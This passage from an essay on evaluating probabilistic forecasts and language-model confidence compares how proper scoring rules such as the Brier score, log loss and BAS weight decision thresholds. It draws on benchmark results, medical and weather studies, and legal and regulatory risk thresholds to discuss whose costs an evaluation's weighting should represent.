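Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, brings these causes together. For forecasts of an average, he proves that squared error gives the same ranking as every other suitable score if three conditions hold:

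- One forecaster has all the information that the other has.
- Any models they use have the correct form.
- They have estimated those models without error.

If any of the three conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score, and Patton argues that in realistic settings it usually does. His argument also applies to probabilities, because a probability is the average of a yes-or-no outcome, and Ehm and colleagues show that scores for averages are also weighted sums over thresholds. Competing language models probably never meet all three conditions, because their developers train them on different data and their stated confidence is rarely calibrated.

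More test questions won't remove the disagreement between rankings. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they see no alternative to choosing the score to fit the use.

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a weighting by arguing that one proper score is best for everyone. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends that every evaluation include log loss. Du's objection to other scores is fair for continuous quantities such as temperature, but it doesn't apply to whether an answer is right. For continuous quantities, log loss is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened, and Du shows that a popular alternative can favour a forecast that gave the actual outcome no probability.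 With two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every score depends only on the probability given to what happened. No proper score for two outcomes rewards a model for giving the actual one a lower probability.

### Weight near certainty and weight where it matters

A score with a lot of weight near t = 1, such as log loss or BAS, may not rank the right model first for a use with a high threshold, even though people who worry about confident errors often choose such a score.

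Suppose we compare models A and B only on the questions where each is most confident. A's confidence is 0.99, and it is right 96% of the time. B's confidence is 0.90, and it is right 90% of the time. A does better on all three scores, even though it is overconfident and B is calibrated.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.039 | 0.090 | lower |
| Log loss | 0.194 | 0.325 | lower |
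| BAS | 0.806 | 0.670 | higher |

Now suppose the model's users have thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. B's confidence is too low for any of them, so they would abstain with B and get 0. Almost all of them would act on A's answers, because its confidence is high enough. If a right answer gains 1, those who act at threshold t get an average payoff of 0.96 − 0.04 × t/(1 − t).

| Threshold | Payoff per question from A | Payoff per question from B |
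|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.97 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0.98 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 0 |

Model A helps users whose thresholds are below 0.96, its true accuracy, and harms those whose thresholds are between 0.96 and 0.99. At 0.98, its errors do so much harm that users lose, on average, as much per question as one right answer is worth. Averaged evenly over thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, A's payoff is −0.61 and B's is 0, so B ranks higher.

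B wins whichever unit of utility is used, but the size of A's loss depends on the unit. If the stake is 1 at every threshold, A's average over the same range is −0.01, which looks trivial.

Splitting the BAS gap into ranges of thresholds shows why the score prefers A.

| Thresholds | A's lead over B in BAS |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.90 | +0.138 |
| 0.90 to 0.96 | +0.023 |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | −0.025 |
| above 0.99 | 0 |

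A is right more often, so it is better for every user with a threshold below 0.90, and those users contribute most of its lead. BAS counts the harm to users with thresholds between 0.96 and 0.99, but that harm is only about a sixth of the credit from all other users. At the usual cap, half of BAS's weight is on thresholds above 0.99, which contribute nothing because neither model ever states a confidence that high. An evaluator who cares about thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 has to put the weight there. Making a score steeper near 1 may only move weight past that range to thresholds where both models abstain.

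A's problem is its confidence, not its answers. If that confidence were 0.96 instead of 0.99, nobody with a threshold above 0.96 would act on the answers, and A would dominate B. This is one reason to consider recalibrating a model before rejecting it.

### How often familiar scores disagree

Crossing curves make a reversal possible, but the scores people use might still agree most of the time. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, call the literature on choosing between proper scores very sparse. In the main empirical study, *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (2013), Merkle and Steyvers scored forecasts of world events with a wide range of proper rules. They note that researchers often find the choice of rule makes little difference, but that this impression comes from a small set of popular rules. Across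 the wider range, their conclusions varied greatly. Hu and Kash summarize that one group of rules ranks forecasters almost identically, while others rank them quite differently.

Solar flare forecasts show both agreement and disagreement. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four agencies' daily forecasts, from 2016 and 2017, of whether a flare of at least a certain strength would occur. Lower is better for all three scores.

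| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | infinite | 0.273 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 |

The NOAA forecast is best on every score, and its Murphy curve shows that it dominates the Korean one, so no weighting could reverse those two. The ranking of the Korean and Irish forecasts does depend on the weighting. The Korean forecast is slightly better on the Brier score, but its log loss is infinite because at least once it gave zero probability to something that happened. Under log loss, one such case outweighs everything else in the record. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1998 called the value judgment behind this unacceptable. Whether that judgment is unacceptable depends on whether anyone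 would stake everything on a stated probability of zero.

In Patton's example from economics, the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts beat those of a panel of professional forecasters under squared error, and the panel beat a survey of consumers. The ranking changed when he used scores that penalize overprediction or underprediction more heavily. All these scores reward an honest forecast of the average, so a faulty score doesn't explain either ranking. Patton concludes that people who request forecasts should announce the one score they will use.

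He also warns that averaging several scores can hide a forecaster's real advantage on the score that matters. A weighted average of proper scores is also a proper score, and its weighting over thresholds is the same average of their weightings. Anyone who combines the Brier score and log loss on a leaderboard to avoid choosing between them is therefore using a third weighting, which perhaps nobody has examined.

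### The BAS benchmark

The April 2026 benchmark in *BAS* is the largest such comparison of language models among the studies discussed here. Wu and colleagues asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence level on each question in three datasets: 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA, and 60 competition mathematics problems from AIME. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the scores matter less today than how the rankings change with the weighting.

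On MedQA, the rankings by accuracy and by BAS are similar. Most models were right on 80% to 92% of the questions, and all had a positive BAS. On SimpleQA, all twelve models had a negative BAS, so the average BAS user would have done better to ignore them. The table shows eight of the models in order of accuracy.

| Model, on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | 60.1% | −0.90 |
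| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 52.7% | −0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 70.5% | −1.30 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | −0.63 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 58.5% | −0.66 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 82.6% | −1.63 |

Grok-3 is the most accurate of the twelve models but only fifth on BAS, while GPT-oss-120b is ninth in accuracy and third on BAS. Calibration error doesn't predict BAS well either. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium have almost the same calibration error, but Llama's BAS is 1.7 points lower because it gave more wrong answers with near-total confidence. A wrong answer scores −2.05 at 0.95 confidence and −8.21 at 0.9999, but the two add almost the same amount to calibration error.

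On AIME, GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the problems and Mistral Small 5.0%, but Mistral Small had the better BAS, −1.68 compared with GPT-4o's −5.06. Reversals among the top models are less reliable. Grok-3 Mini was the most accurate at 85%, and GPT-oss-120b had the best BAS, 0.57 compared with Grok-3 Mini's 0.48, but with 60 problems the margins of error are several times larger than that gap.

Accuracy puts all its weight on a threshold of 0, and calibration error isn't a proper score, so these reversals don't yet show that two reasonable weightings would rank the confidence of real language models differently. Wu and colleagues report that BAS and log loss are highly correlated across the 36 combinations of model and dataset. That is partly because both scores use the same logarithm for wrong answers, and partly because the datasets differ so much in difficulty that almost any two sensible scores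 would correlate across them.

The published figures imply that BAS ranks Mistral Small above Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA, while the Brier score ranks Llama higher. If Mistral Small was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 0.109 + 0.826 = 0.935. Even if all its right answers had full confidence, its wrong answers would average 0.927, and its Brier score would be at least 0.891 × 0.927² = 0.77. Llama's average confidence was at most 0.194 + 0.681 = 0.875. If its right answers were on average at least as confident as its wrong ones, its Brier score was at most 0.73. Both assumptions are mild for models this overconfident.

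Llama does better on the Brier score and on accuracy minus the Brier score, while Mistral Small does better on BAS by 1.3 points. The BAS figures suggest that Mistral Small gave most of its wrong answers a confidence of around 0.95, whereas Llama's confidence in its wrong answers ranged from quite low to almost 1. A user with a threshold of 0.8 would act on fewer wrong answers from Llama, but at a threshold of 0.99 they would act on fewer from Mistral Small.

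### A weak test of sensitivity

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the weighting matters by rescoring three of the models with the even, 2t and 3t² threshold densities. Each cell gives the three scores in that order.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | −0.48, −0.79, −0.93 | −0.90, −1.55, −1.94 | −1.11, −1.77, −2.16 |
| AIME | 0.45, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.10, 0.06 | −5.06, −9.51, −13.61 |
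| MedQA | 0.76, 0.67, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.63, 0.56 | 0.70, 0.57, 0.47 |

DeepSeek-R1 is first, Grok-3 second and GPT-4o third in every case. (GPT-4o's standard SimpleQA score is −1.11 here and −1.30 in the main results, but it comes third either way.)

The three versions are too similar to test whether the ranking is robust. Because of BAS's factor 1/(1 − t), all three weightings grow without limit as t approaches 1, and close to 1 they are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. So a model that gives many wrong answers with confidence 0.9999 does badly on all three. On AIME, for example, GPT-4o's loss grows by a factor of 2.7 from the first version to the last, as does the penalty for a single wrong answer with confidence 0.9999.

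A stronger test would include weightings that emphasize different thresholds, such as the Brier weighting or a narrow band around 0.8. The benchmark already reports accuracy, which is equivalent to putting all the weight on a threshold of 0. Grok-3 was more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA, so this weighting reverses the order of the top two models, although the three-point gap is within the margin of error.

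How the models were asked for their confidence affected the rankings more than these three weightings did. When five models gave an answer and a confidence directly, GPT-4o-mini came last on SimpleQA with −3.86, far behind Grok-3 Mini at −0.86. When Wu and colleagues instead had each model list three candidate answers with probabilities and took the most likely one, GPT-4o-mini rose to −0.42, ahead of Grok-3 Mini at −0.50, though accuracy barely changed. An evaluator comparing weightings should therefore keep the prompt the same, and a buyer should check that the benchmark and the product use the same method to get confidence from the model.

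In the autumn 2026 results on Artificial Analysis's factual benchmark, the ranking of two current models depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses k, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 68 − 22k per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 − 5k. Claude leads when k is below 9/17, or about 0.53, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.35. The official index sets k at 1, which puts Gemini ahead. At a threshold of 0.9, where k is 9, Gemini would score 14 and Claude −130.

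These figures assume that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. They would probably abstain more often if the prompt stated a penalty of 9, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did. The calculation therefore describes users who don't tell the models the penalty for an error and who accept the models' decisions about when to answer.

### A model that is worst overall and best for the decision

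The clearest reversal on real data is in a breast-cancer risk study by Flores and colleagues and involves low thresholds. Doctors can offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk, but guidelines differ on how high the risk should be. An older standard is 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and 2% is also common.

The researchers compared four models on data from a US screening consortium. Two were logistic regressions, with and without breast density as an input. The other two used XGBoost, a form of boosting, and the researchers changed the training of one so that it used 2% as its internal decision threshold. They scored all four models over the whole range of thresholds, and then with a bounded-threshold Brier score, which counts only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

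| Model | ROC area | Brier score | Log loss | Brier score, 1.66% to 3% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier score and log loss over the whole range, but over the thresholds that guidelines recommend, its loss is 18% lower than the others'. Anyone choosing by the usual scores would have rejected the best model for this decision. Log loss bounded to the same range is also lower for the modified model (0.0123 against 0.0153), so the reversal comes from the choice of range, not the shape of the weighting within it.

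Flores and colleagues also checked whether the result depends on the exact limits. The modified model stays ahead when the limits move moderately, but as the range widens towards 0 to 1, its loss at higher thresholds rises steeply and eventually puts it last. So an evaluator needs to know roughly where the relevant thresholds are, though they don't have to settle the dispute between 1.66%, 2% and 3%.

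However, for this decision, doctors would have done better to give the drug to every woman than to follow any of the three other models. Treating everyone leads to a loss of t for each woman who would not develop cancer and 0 for each who would. With the Brier weighting, this adds up to at most 0.03² − 0.0166² = 0.00062 over the range, compared with 0.00066 for the ordinary models, assuming that the published figures are totals over the range, as their size suggests. The modified model's loss is roughly a tenth lower than that of treating everyone.

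The ordinary models probably put nearly all the women below 1.66%, which would explain why their bounded scores are the same to three digits. Their overall Brier scores did not show this, because thresholds from 1.66% to 3% account for only 1.3% of the Brier score's weight.

The study used only one dataset, and the modified model had an advantage because it was trained for a threshold inside the range. The results therefore don't show how often such reversals happen. But developers who know what decision their model will be used for can train it in the same way, and an evaluation that weights all thresholds equally may then give the model a worse score because of that training.

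## Whose costs the weighting should represent

A company that supplies a model, a person who relies on its answer and a stranger the answer affects can each assign a different loss to the same mistake. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose gains and losses to count before estimating the stake at each threshold.

### When other people pay for the error

A deployer, an organization that puts a model to use, might gain 1 from a right answer and lose 9 from a wrong one. Its threshold is then 9/(1 + 9) = 0.90. Suppose each wrong answer also causes other people a loss of 90, which the deployer doesn't bear. With that loss included, the total loss is 99 and the threshold is 0.99, the same as in the medication example.

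Giving an answer that has a 90% to 99% chance of being right has a positive expected value for the deployer but a negative one overall. At 95%, the deployer's expected gain is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 and the expected loss to others is 0.05 × 90 = 4.50, for a net loss of 4.

A score with all its weight on the deployer's threshold can therefore rank the model that does more harm higher. Suppose two calibrated models, E and F, each answer 1,000 questions. E's confidence is 0.95 on every answer. F's is 0.995 on 400 answers and 0.80 on the other 600. The deployer acts on every answer with confidence above 0.90.

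| Model | Answers acted on | Wrong answers among them | Deployer's payoff | Everyone's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | −4,000 |
| F | 400 | 2 | 380 | 200 |

The deployer prefers E, which makes everyone combined 4,000 worse off. At a threshold of 0.99, nobody would act on E's answers, so E would score 0 and F would rank first with 200. The outside harm also raises the stake from 10 to 100, so this use should get ten times the weight as well as a higher threshold.

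Liability law can close part of the gap. If the deployer must pay a share s of the outside harm, its own threshold becomes (9 + 90s)/(10 + 90s). Paying a tenth of the harm raises it from 0.90 to 0.95, and paying half raises it to 0.98.

Counting the effects on other people can also lower the threshold. If a right answer is worth a further 9 to them and a wrong one does them no harm, including them lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 9/19, or about 0.47. A hospital that worries mainly about lawsuits might hold back warnings that its patients would want.

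### Who could supply the costs

Deployers have a strong practical claim to have the weighting represent their costs. They know what the model is for, they can see what happens after it answers, and they usually set the cut-off. A score that leaves out their costs won't help them choose a model. But they have little reason to count harm that they don't bear themselves.

Users often bear the consequences and know things about their own situation that others don't. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* argues on these grounds that a medical classifier's sensitivity should follow human feedback instead of a fixed norm. Letting users set the threshold works well when the harm falls on them, as with the prostate patients who disagreed about side effects, but badly when they can pass the harm on to someone else, as when a landlord relies on a model's guess about a tenant. Many users also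 couldn't say what their threshold is.

People who never chose the system have the strongest moral claim, because they can't switch to another model or decline to rely on it. But their losses have to be added to other people's gains and losses. In the example above, they gain 0 from a right answer and lose 90 from a wrong one, so counting only them would give a threshold of 90/90 = 1, and no answer would ever be good enough. Someone else usually has to estimate their losses.

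A regulator can do that adding up, and it answers to the public for the result. But its rules have to cover many uses at once. It may also set thresholds too high, because people notice the harm done by a product more easily than the benefit of one they never got.

The remaining option is for the evaluator to choose the weighting, often before anyone knows who the users are. Wu and colleagues do this with BAS, offering its even spread of thresholds as a default for general use. Developers can't easily skew a default in their favor when it was chosen by someone who sells no model. But the evaluator has no mandate from the people affected and bears none of their losses.

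One benchmark can mix several of these perspectives. In UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues had the AI judges imagine "an ordinary adult" relying on each wrong answer, so the harm counted is harm to the user. Their penalty for a needless refusal represents the limited capacity of customer support or other systems, which is mostly the deployer's burden. They show that capping the number of such refusals is equivalent to applying a fixed penalty to each one. The order of the 20 models hardly changed with penalties between 0.5 and 4, but it shifted noticeably from 8 upwards, and higher penalties favored models that attempt more questions.

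The harm ratings also needed a unit, because comparisons between questions showed only how bad one error was relative to another. Lei and colleagues set the median loss at 2, citing experiments in which people weighed losses of money about twice as heavily as gains. With their standard penalty of 2 for refusing, an answerable question with the median loss has a threshold of (2 − 2)/(1 + 2) = 0, so a model should attempt it however low its confidence. The most harmful question, with a loss of about 105, has a threshold of only 0.97.

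As a check, 25 graduate students rated 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. This is fair evidence that the models order harms roughly as people do, but not that the unit is right. If the median loss were 20, the ranking of harms would be the same, but the median threshold would be 0.86 and the highest would be above 0.99.

For a high-stakes use, the most defensible starting point is probably to count everyone who gains or loses from the decision, and to let users set their own thresholds only where errors would mainly harm them. This leaves open how much each person's loss should count.

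### The social planner's problem

Economists call this a social planner's problem. The planner is an imaginary official who must decide how much weight to give each person's welfare when adding it all up. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2010), in *Optimal binary prediction for group decision making*, applied the idea to a forecaster who publishes one probability, such as the chance of rain, for people facing different decisions. They proposed fitting the forecasting model to maximize the group's welfare.

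*Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) connects this to proper scoring rules. It interprets the weighting as the density of thresholds in the population the forecaster wants to inform, and points out that choosing a score means favoring some decision makers over others.

In one example, a coastal town is waiting for a storm. A fisherman who goes out in a storm may lose his boat or his life, so he stays in port even if the risk is as low as, say, 25%. A restaurant owner loses money if she sends staff home and the storm never comes, so she keeps them on until the risk reaches 75%. At a forecast of 50%, the fisherman stays in port and the restaurant keeps its full staff.

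Suppose that the true chance of a storm is 50%, forecast G is 80% and forecast H is 20%. With G, everyone prepares for a storm, which is right for the fishermen but costs each restaurant owner an extra |0.50 − 0.75| = 0.25 on average. With H, nobody prepares, which is right for the restaurant owners but costs each fisherman an extra 0.25 on average. G and H have the same expected Brier score and the same expected log loss.

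If the town has 300 fishermen and 100 restaurants, a planner who counts heads puts the costs of G and H at 25 and 75, and prefers G. A planner who weights people by revenue, with each restaurant taking in five times as much as a fisherman, puts the costs at 125 and 75, and prefers H. Elliott and colleagues mention both population and revenue as possible bases for the weights, and say that the reasons for a choice may be social, political or economic, but they don't argue for one. Revenue seems a poor basis here, because it would give a fisherman's life less weight than a restaurant's loss of business on a slow evening.

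The Brier score, log loss and most other popular rules are symmetric, so they give a threshold of 0.1 the same weight as a threshold of 0.9. Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why that should be right in general. In their example, officials must decide whether to admit a plant or animal that might become invasive. Consumers lose most if officials wrongly declare it safe, while importers lose most if officials wrongly declare it dangerous. A symmetric score counts the two sides equally, which may be wrong when public safety is at stake. Similarly, student lenders would rather see too many borrowers flagged as likely to default, while students would rather see too few.

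For such cases they recommend asymmetric rules. They describe one of these, which has the same weighting as BAS, as favoring people who are very averse to false positives. For a language model, a false positive is a wrong answer that someone acts on. BAS therefore corresponds to a planner who gives priority to the people most afraid of wrong answers, or who believes those people have the most at stake.

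True probabilities suit every user, so if models stated them, a planner would have nothing to decide. Real models make errors, and the weighting determines which users those errors harm. However, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu found conditions under which standard fitting methods, including the one that minimizes log loss, are best for the group in large samples even when the model is wrong. Elliott and colleagues examined when the choice of score makes no difference to an imperfect model. In the case they could solve exactly, this happens only if the data have symmetries that they consider unlikely in practice.

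### How an average hides a small group

A score that weights everyone equally can still barely reflect the results for the people with the most to lose. Suppose 1,000 users ask one question each, and 990 have a threshold of 0.5 while 10 have a threshold of 0.99. Each user gains 1 from a right answer. One model states 0.95 confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time. Another states 0.995 and is right 97% of the time.

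| Model | Payoff at t = 0.5 | Payoff at t = 0.99 | Average over 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 95% right | 0.90 | 0 | 0.891 |
| Overconfident, 97% right | 0.94 | −2.00 | 0.911 |

The second model has the better average, although each of the ten cautious users would be better off ignoring it. Their combined loss of 20 is outweighed by a gain of 0.04 for each of the other 990 users. These payoffs already give each cautious user fifty times the stake of an ordinary user, and with equal stakes their loss would affect the average even less.

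Whether this trade is acceptable depends on who the ten are. The average may be a fair summary if they are volunteers paid for the risk, but if they are hospital patients, few people would accept small conveniences for everyone else as compensation. A planner could give the ten a larger welfare weight. With these numbers, the honest model wins once each of them counts about twice as much as an ordinary user.

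Another option is to rank models by the loss of whichever group does worst. This still rewards honest probabilities, but it uses no fixed weighting, since the worst-off group can differ from model to model. It would also let a tiny gain for that group outweigh much worse results for all the others. Reporting each group's result next to the average is simpler and gives readers more information.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) compares weather forecasts for users who care about only two thresholds, 9.5% and 29.5%. It weights these two equally and gives no weight to other thresholds, so a user with a threshold of 60% is not represented. Either an automated forecast or the official one could appear better calibrated, depending on whether the comparison used these two thresholds or all of them. The difference between the two forecasts was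 not statistically significant, so the example illustrates how the choice of thresholds can affect the result but doesn't show how large the effect is.

### A value judgment or a neutral default

Neyman argues in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) that choosing a proper scoring rule is a value judgment about which differences between probabilities matter. Under log loss, 1% and 0.1% are very different, while under the Brier score they are nearly the same. He first made this argument with Tim Roughgarden in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021).

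Under the Brier score, stating 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds as much to the expected penalty as stating 49.1% when the true chance is 50%. Under log loss, the first mistake adds about 87 times as much as the second.

Neyman's example of a use for log loss is hurricane preparation. A 0.1% chance of a major hurricane may not be worth preparing for, a 1% chance could justify significant preparations, and a 10% chance could mean a mandatory evacuation, so officials need a score that separates small probabilities. He suggests the Brier score for a consultant who is looking for the closest races in an election and doesn't care whether a hopeless candidate has a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The hurricane example is convincing, but in the election example his reasoning seems to support a score with extra weight around one half, which the Brier score doesn't have.

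Many researchers would rather not make this judgment. Hand and Anagnostopoulos report that some users of the H measure were unwilling to choose a distribution of costs for their own problem and asked for a new standard one. A standard distribution would make results from different papers comparable and prevent researchers from picking the weighting that makes their own model look best.

Some arguments for a particular default have nothing to do with users' costs. For example, Machete reports an analysis in which risk-averse forecasters departed least from honest reports when they were scored with log loss. This is a good reason to use log loss for paying human experts, but it has little bearing on which of two finished models will do less harm.

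Even if a default weighting is neutral between developers because they all face the same rule, it can't be neutral between users. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the thresholds that log loss emphasizes as those of a "test-taker", who loses almost nothing by guessing, and a "fully honest" model, which answers only when almost certain. Few real users resemble the test-taker. Yet the Brier score and log loss both put half of their weight on thresholds below 0.5, which represent users who would act on an answer that is more likely wrong than right. Acting on such an answer makes sense for a programmer who can test the code, but not for a patient asking about a dose.

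Accuracy has stranger implications, though it looks even more neutral. Flores and colleagues note that in criminal sentencing it treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In prostate screening, if an untreated cancer means death, it implies that the sexual side effects of treatment are half as bad as dying. Scores for richer forecasts also imply particular costs. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) points out that anyone who uses the usual score for forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, such as tomorrow's temperature, assumes that the score's cost structure fits the task.

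Neyman is right that the judgment is unavoidable, but that doesn't mean every evaluator should make a new one. A published default with a stated weighting is reasonable for a general leaderboard. For a known high-stakes use, convenience is a weak reason to choose a default that doesn't reflect what is at stake for the people affected.

### Thresholds that public institutions already use

An evaluator who doesn't want to invent costs can look for a threshold that courts, health agencies or safety regulators have already set. Because these institutions are accountable and others can challenge their decisions, their thresholds have an authority that those chosen by a benchmark's designers lack.

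Criminal law is the most familiar example. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of 100, which raises the threshold to about 0.99. In ordinary civil cases, a claim has to be more likely true than not, so the threshold is 0.5.

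Courts generally avoid giving jurors a number for "beyond reasonable doubt". In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein polled fellow federal judges in New York, and those who gave a figure put it between 76% and 95%. These figures correspond to cost ratios of about 3 and 19, so judges in the same district disagreed widely about the standard. The standard also applies only to the verdict. Police need much less certainty to open an investigation, so a model that suggests leads to detectives shouldn't use the threshold for conviction.

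In 2014, NICE, which advises England's health service, lowered the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke at which doctors should offer statins from 20% to 10%. This cut the implied cost ratio from 1/4 to 1/9. The drugs had become much cheaper, and NICE counts the cost to the health service as well as the effects on patients. Its threshold is therefore for a publicly funded system at a particular drug price. A patient who dislikes taking pills, or who pays for them, may reasonably set a higher one.

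Safety engineers usually limit how often harm may occur. Aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In 2001 guidance, the UK's Health and Safety Executive set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for people at work and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Official bodies rarely quantify, as this tenfold difference does, the extra protection owed to people who didn't choose a risk.

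Converting such a limit into a requirement for a model requires further assumptions. If a person is exposed to 100 of a model's answers a year and one wrong answer in 1,000 is fatal, an error rate e produces a yearly risk of death of 100 × e/1,000. Keeping this risk below 1 in 10,000 requires e to be below 0.001. A calibrated model meets the limit if people act only on answers with confidence above 0.999, but a lower threshold can also be enough if confidence in most answers is far above it. The limit also doesn't account for the value of right answers, so it can't replace a cost ratio. It works better as an extra condition that models must meet before their scores are compared.

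### What the EU AI Act and NIST leave open

The EU AI Act doesn't set a cost ratio or a decision threshold. Its duties for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, fall mostly on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. Article 9 requires providers to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so harm to outsiders counts. Providers must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but they define these themselves. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges it.

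Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. It also provides for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It does not specify how to weigh one kind of error against another, so a provider could apparently declare plain accuracy if it can defend that as appropriate. Declaring the metric at least lets a buyer work out the weighting and object to it.

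NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is more explicit about who decides. It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organization, or of another party involved with the system, to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Laws, industry norms and communities may influence the level. Where no guidelines exist, the organization should define and document a reasonable tolerance itself. In its discussion of accuracy, the framework mentions false positive and false negative rates but doesn't specify how to trade them off.

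NIST recommends consulting users and affected communities when assessing a system, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organization that is comfortable with the risk it creates for others can therefore decide it has little need to consult them. Under both documents, a deployer or provider with a private threshold of 0.90 is usually the first to decide whether the outside loss of 90 counts.

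## Ways to choose a weighting for a high-stakes use

Once someone has decided whose losses count, an evaluator still has to turn those losses into a weighting. The methods range from picking one threshold to picking none. Two invented cases make them easier to compare.

Suppose a pharmacy is choosing between two calibrated models to answer questions about medicines, and will use only answers with confidence above a threshold near 0.99. Model J assigns 0.995 confidence to 60% of its answers and 0.90 to the rest, while model K assigns 0.985 to all of them. A river authority is also choosing between two calibrated models, and will issue a flood warning when the predicted chance of flooding is above a threshold near 0.02. Over 10,000 nights with 100 floods, model M gives a 9% chance of flooding on 1,000 nights, 90 of which flood, and about 0.1% on the others. Model N gives a 50% chance on 100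 nights, 50 of which flood, and about 0.5% on the others.

K beats J on accuracy (98.5% against 95.7%), on accuracy minus the Brier score (0.97 against 0.92) and on BAS (0.92 against 0.85). N has a better Brier score than M (0.0075 against 0.0092), and their log losses are almost equal. Someone who looked only at these scores would probably buy K and N.

### One agreed threshold

The simplest method is to agree on a threshold and compare what users would gain at that threshold. Vickers and Elkin brought this method into medicine with *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, requires only a threshold and the model's test data.

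The decision-maker sets the threshold by judging a trade-off. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor deciding on a prostate biopsy. She would skip it at a 1% risk of aggressive cancer and do it at 99%. She then considers 2% and 98%, and keeps narrowing the range until she is unsure. She might say she would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which puts her threshold at 10%.

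Trial data can sometimes help set the decision threshold. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients a side effect that is just as harmful. The threshold is then a 10% risk of a heart attack, because at that risk the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, which equals the rate of side effects. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

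The pharmacy has to decide how many right answers would make up for one wrong dose. The table shows the average net gain per question at several thresholds, counting each right answer as a gain of 1.

| Threshold | Right answers per wrong dose | Payoff from J | Payoff from K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.97 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.30 | 0 |

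K is the better model at decision thresholds below 0.97, and J is better above that. At a threshold of 0.99, nobody would act on any of K's answers, even though more of K's answers are right than of J's.

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed flood as 49 for the river authority, M's errors total 1,400 over the 10,000 nights and N's total 2,500. Never warning would give a total of 4,900, and warning every night would give 9,900. Decision curve analysis always includes these two default policies, because a model that can't beat them isn't worth using.

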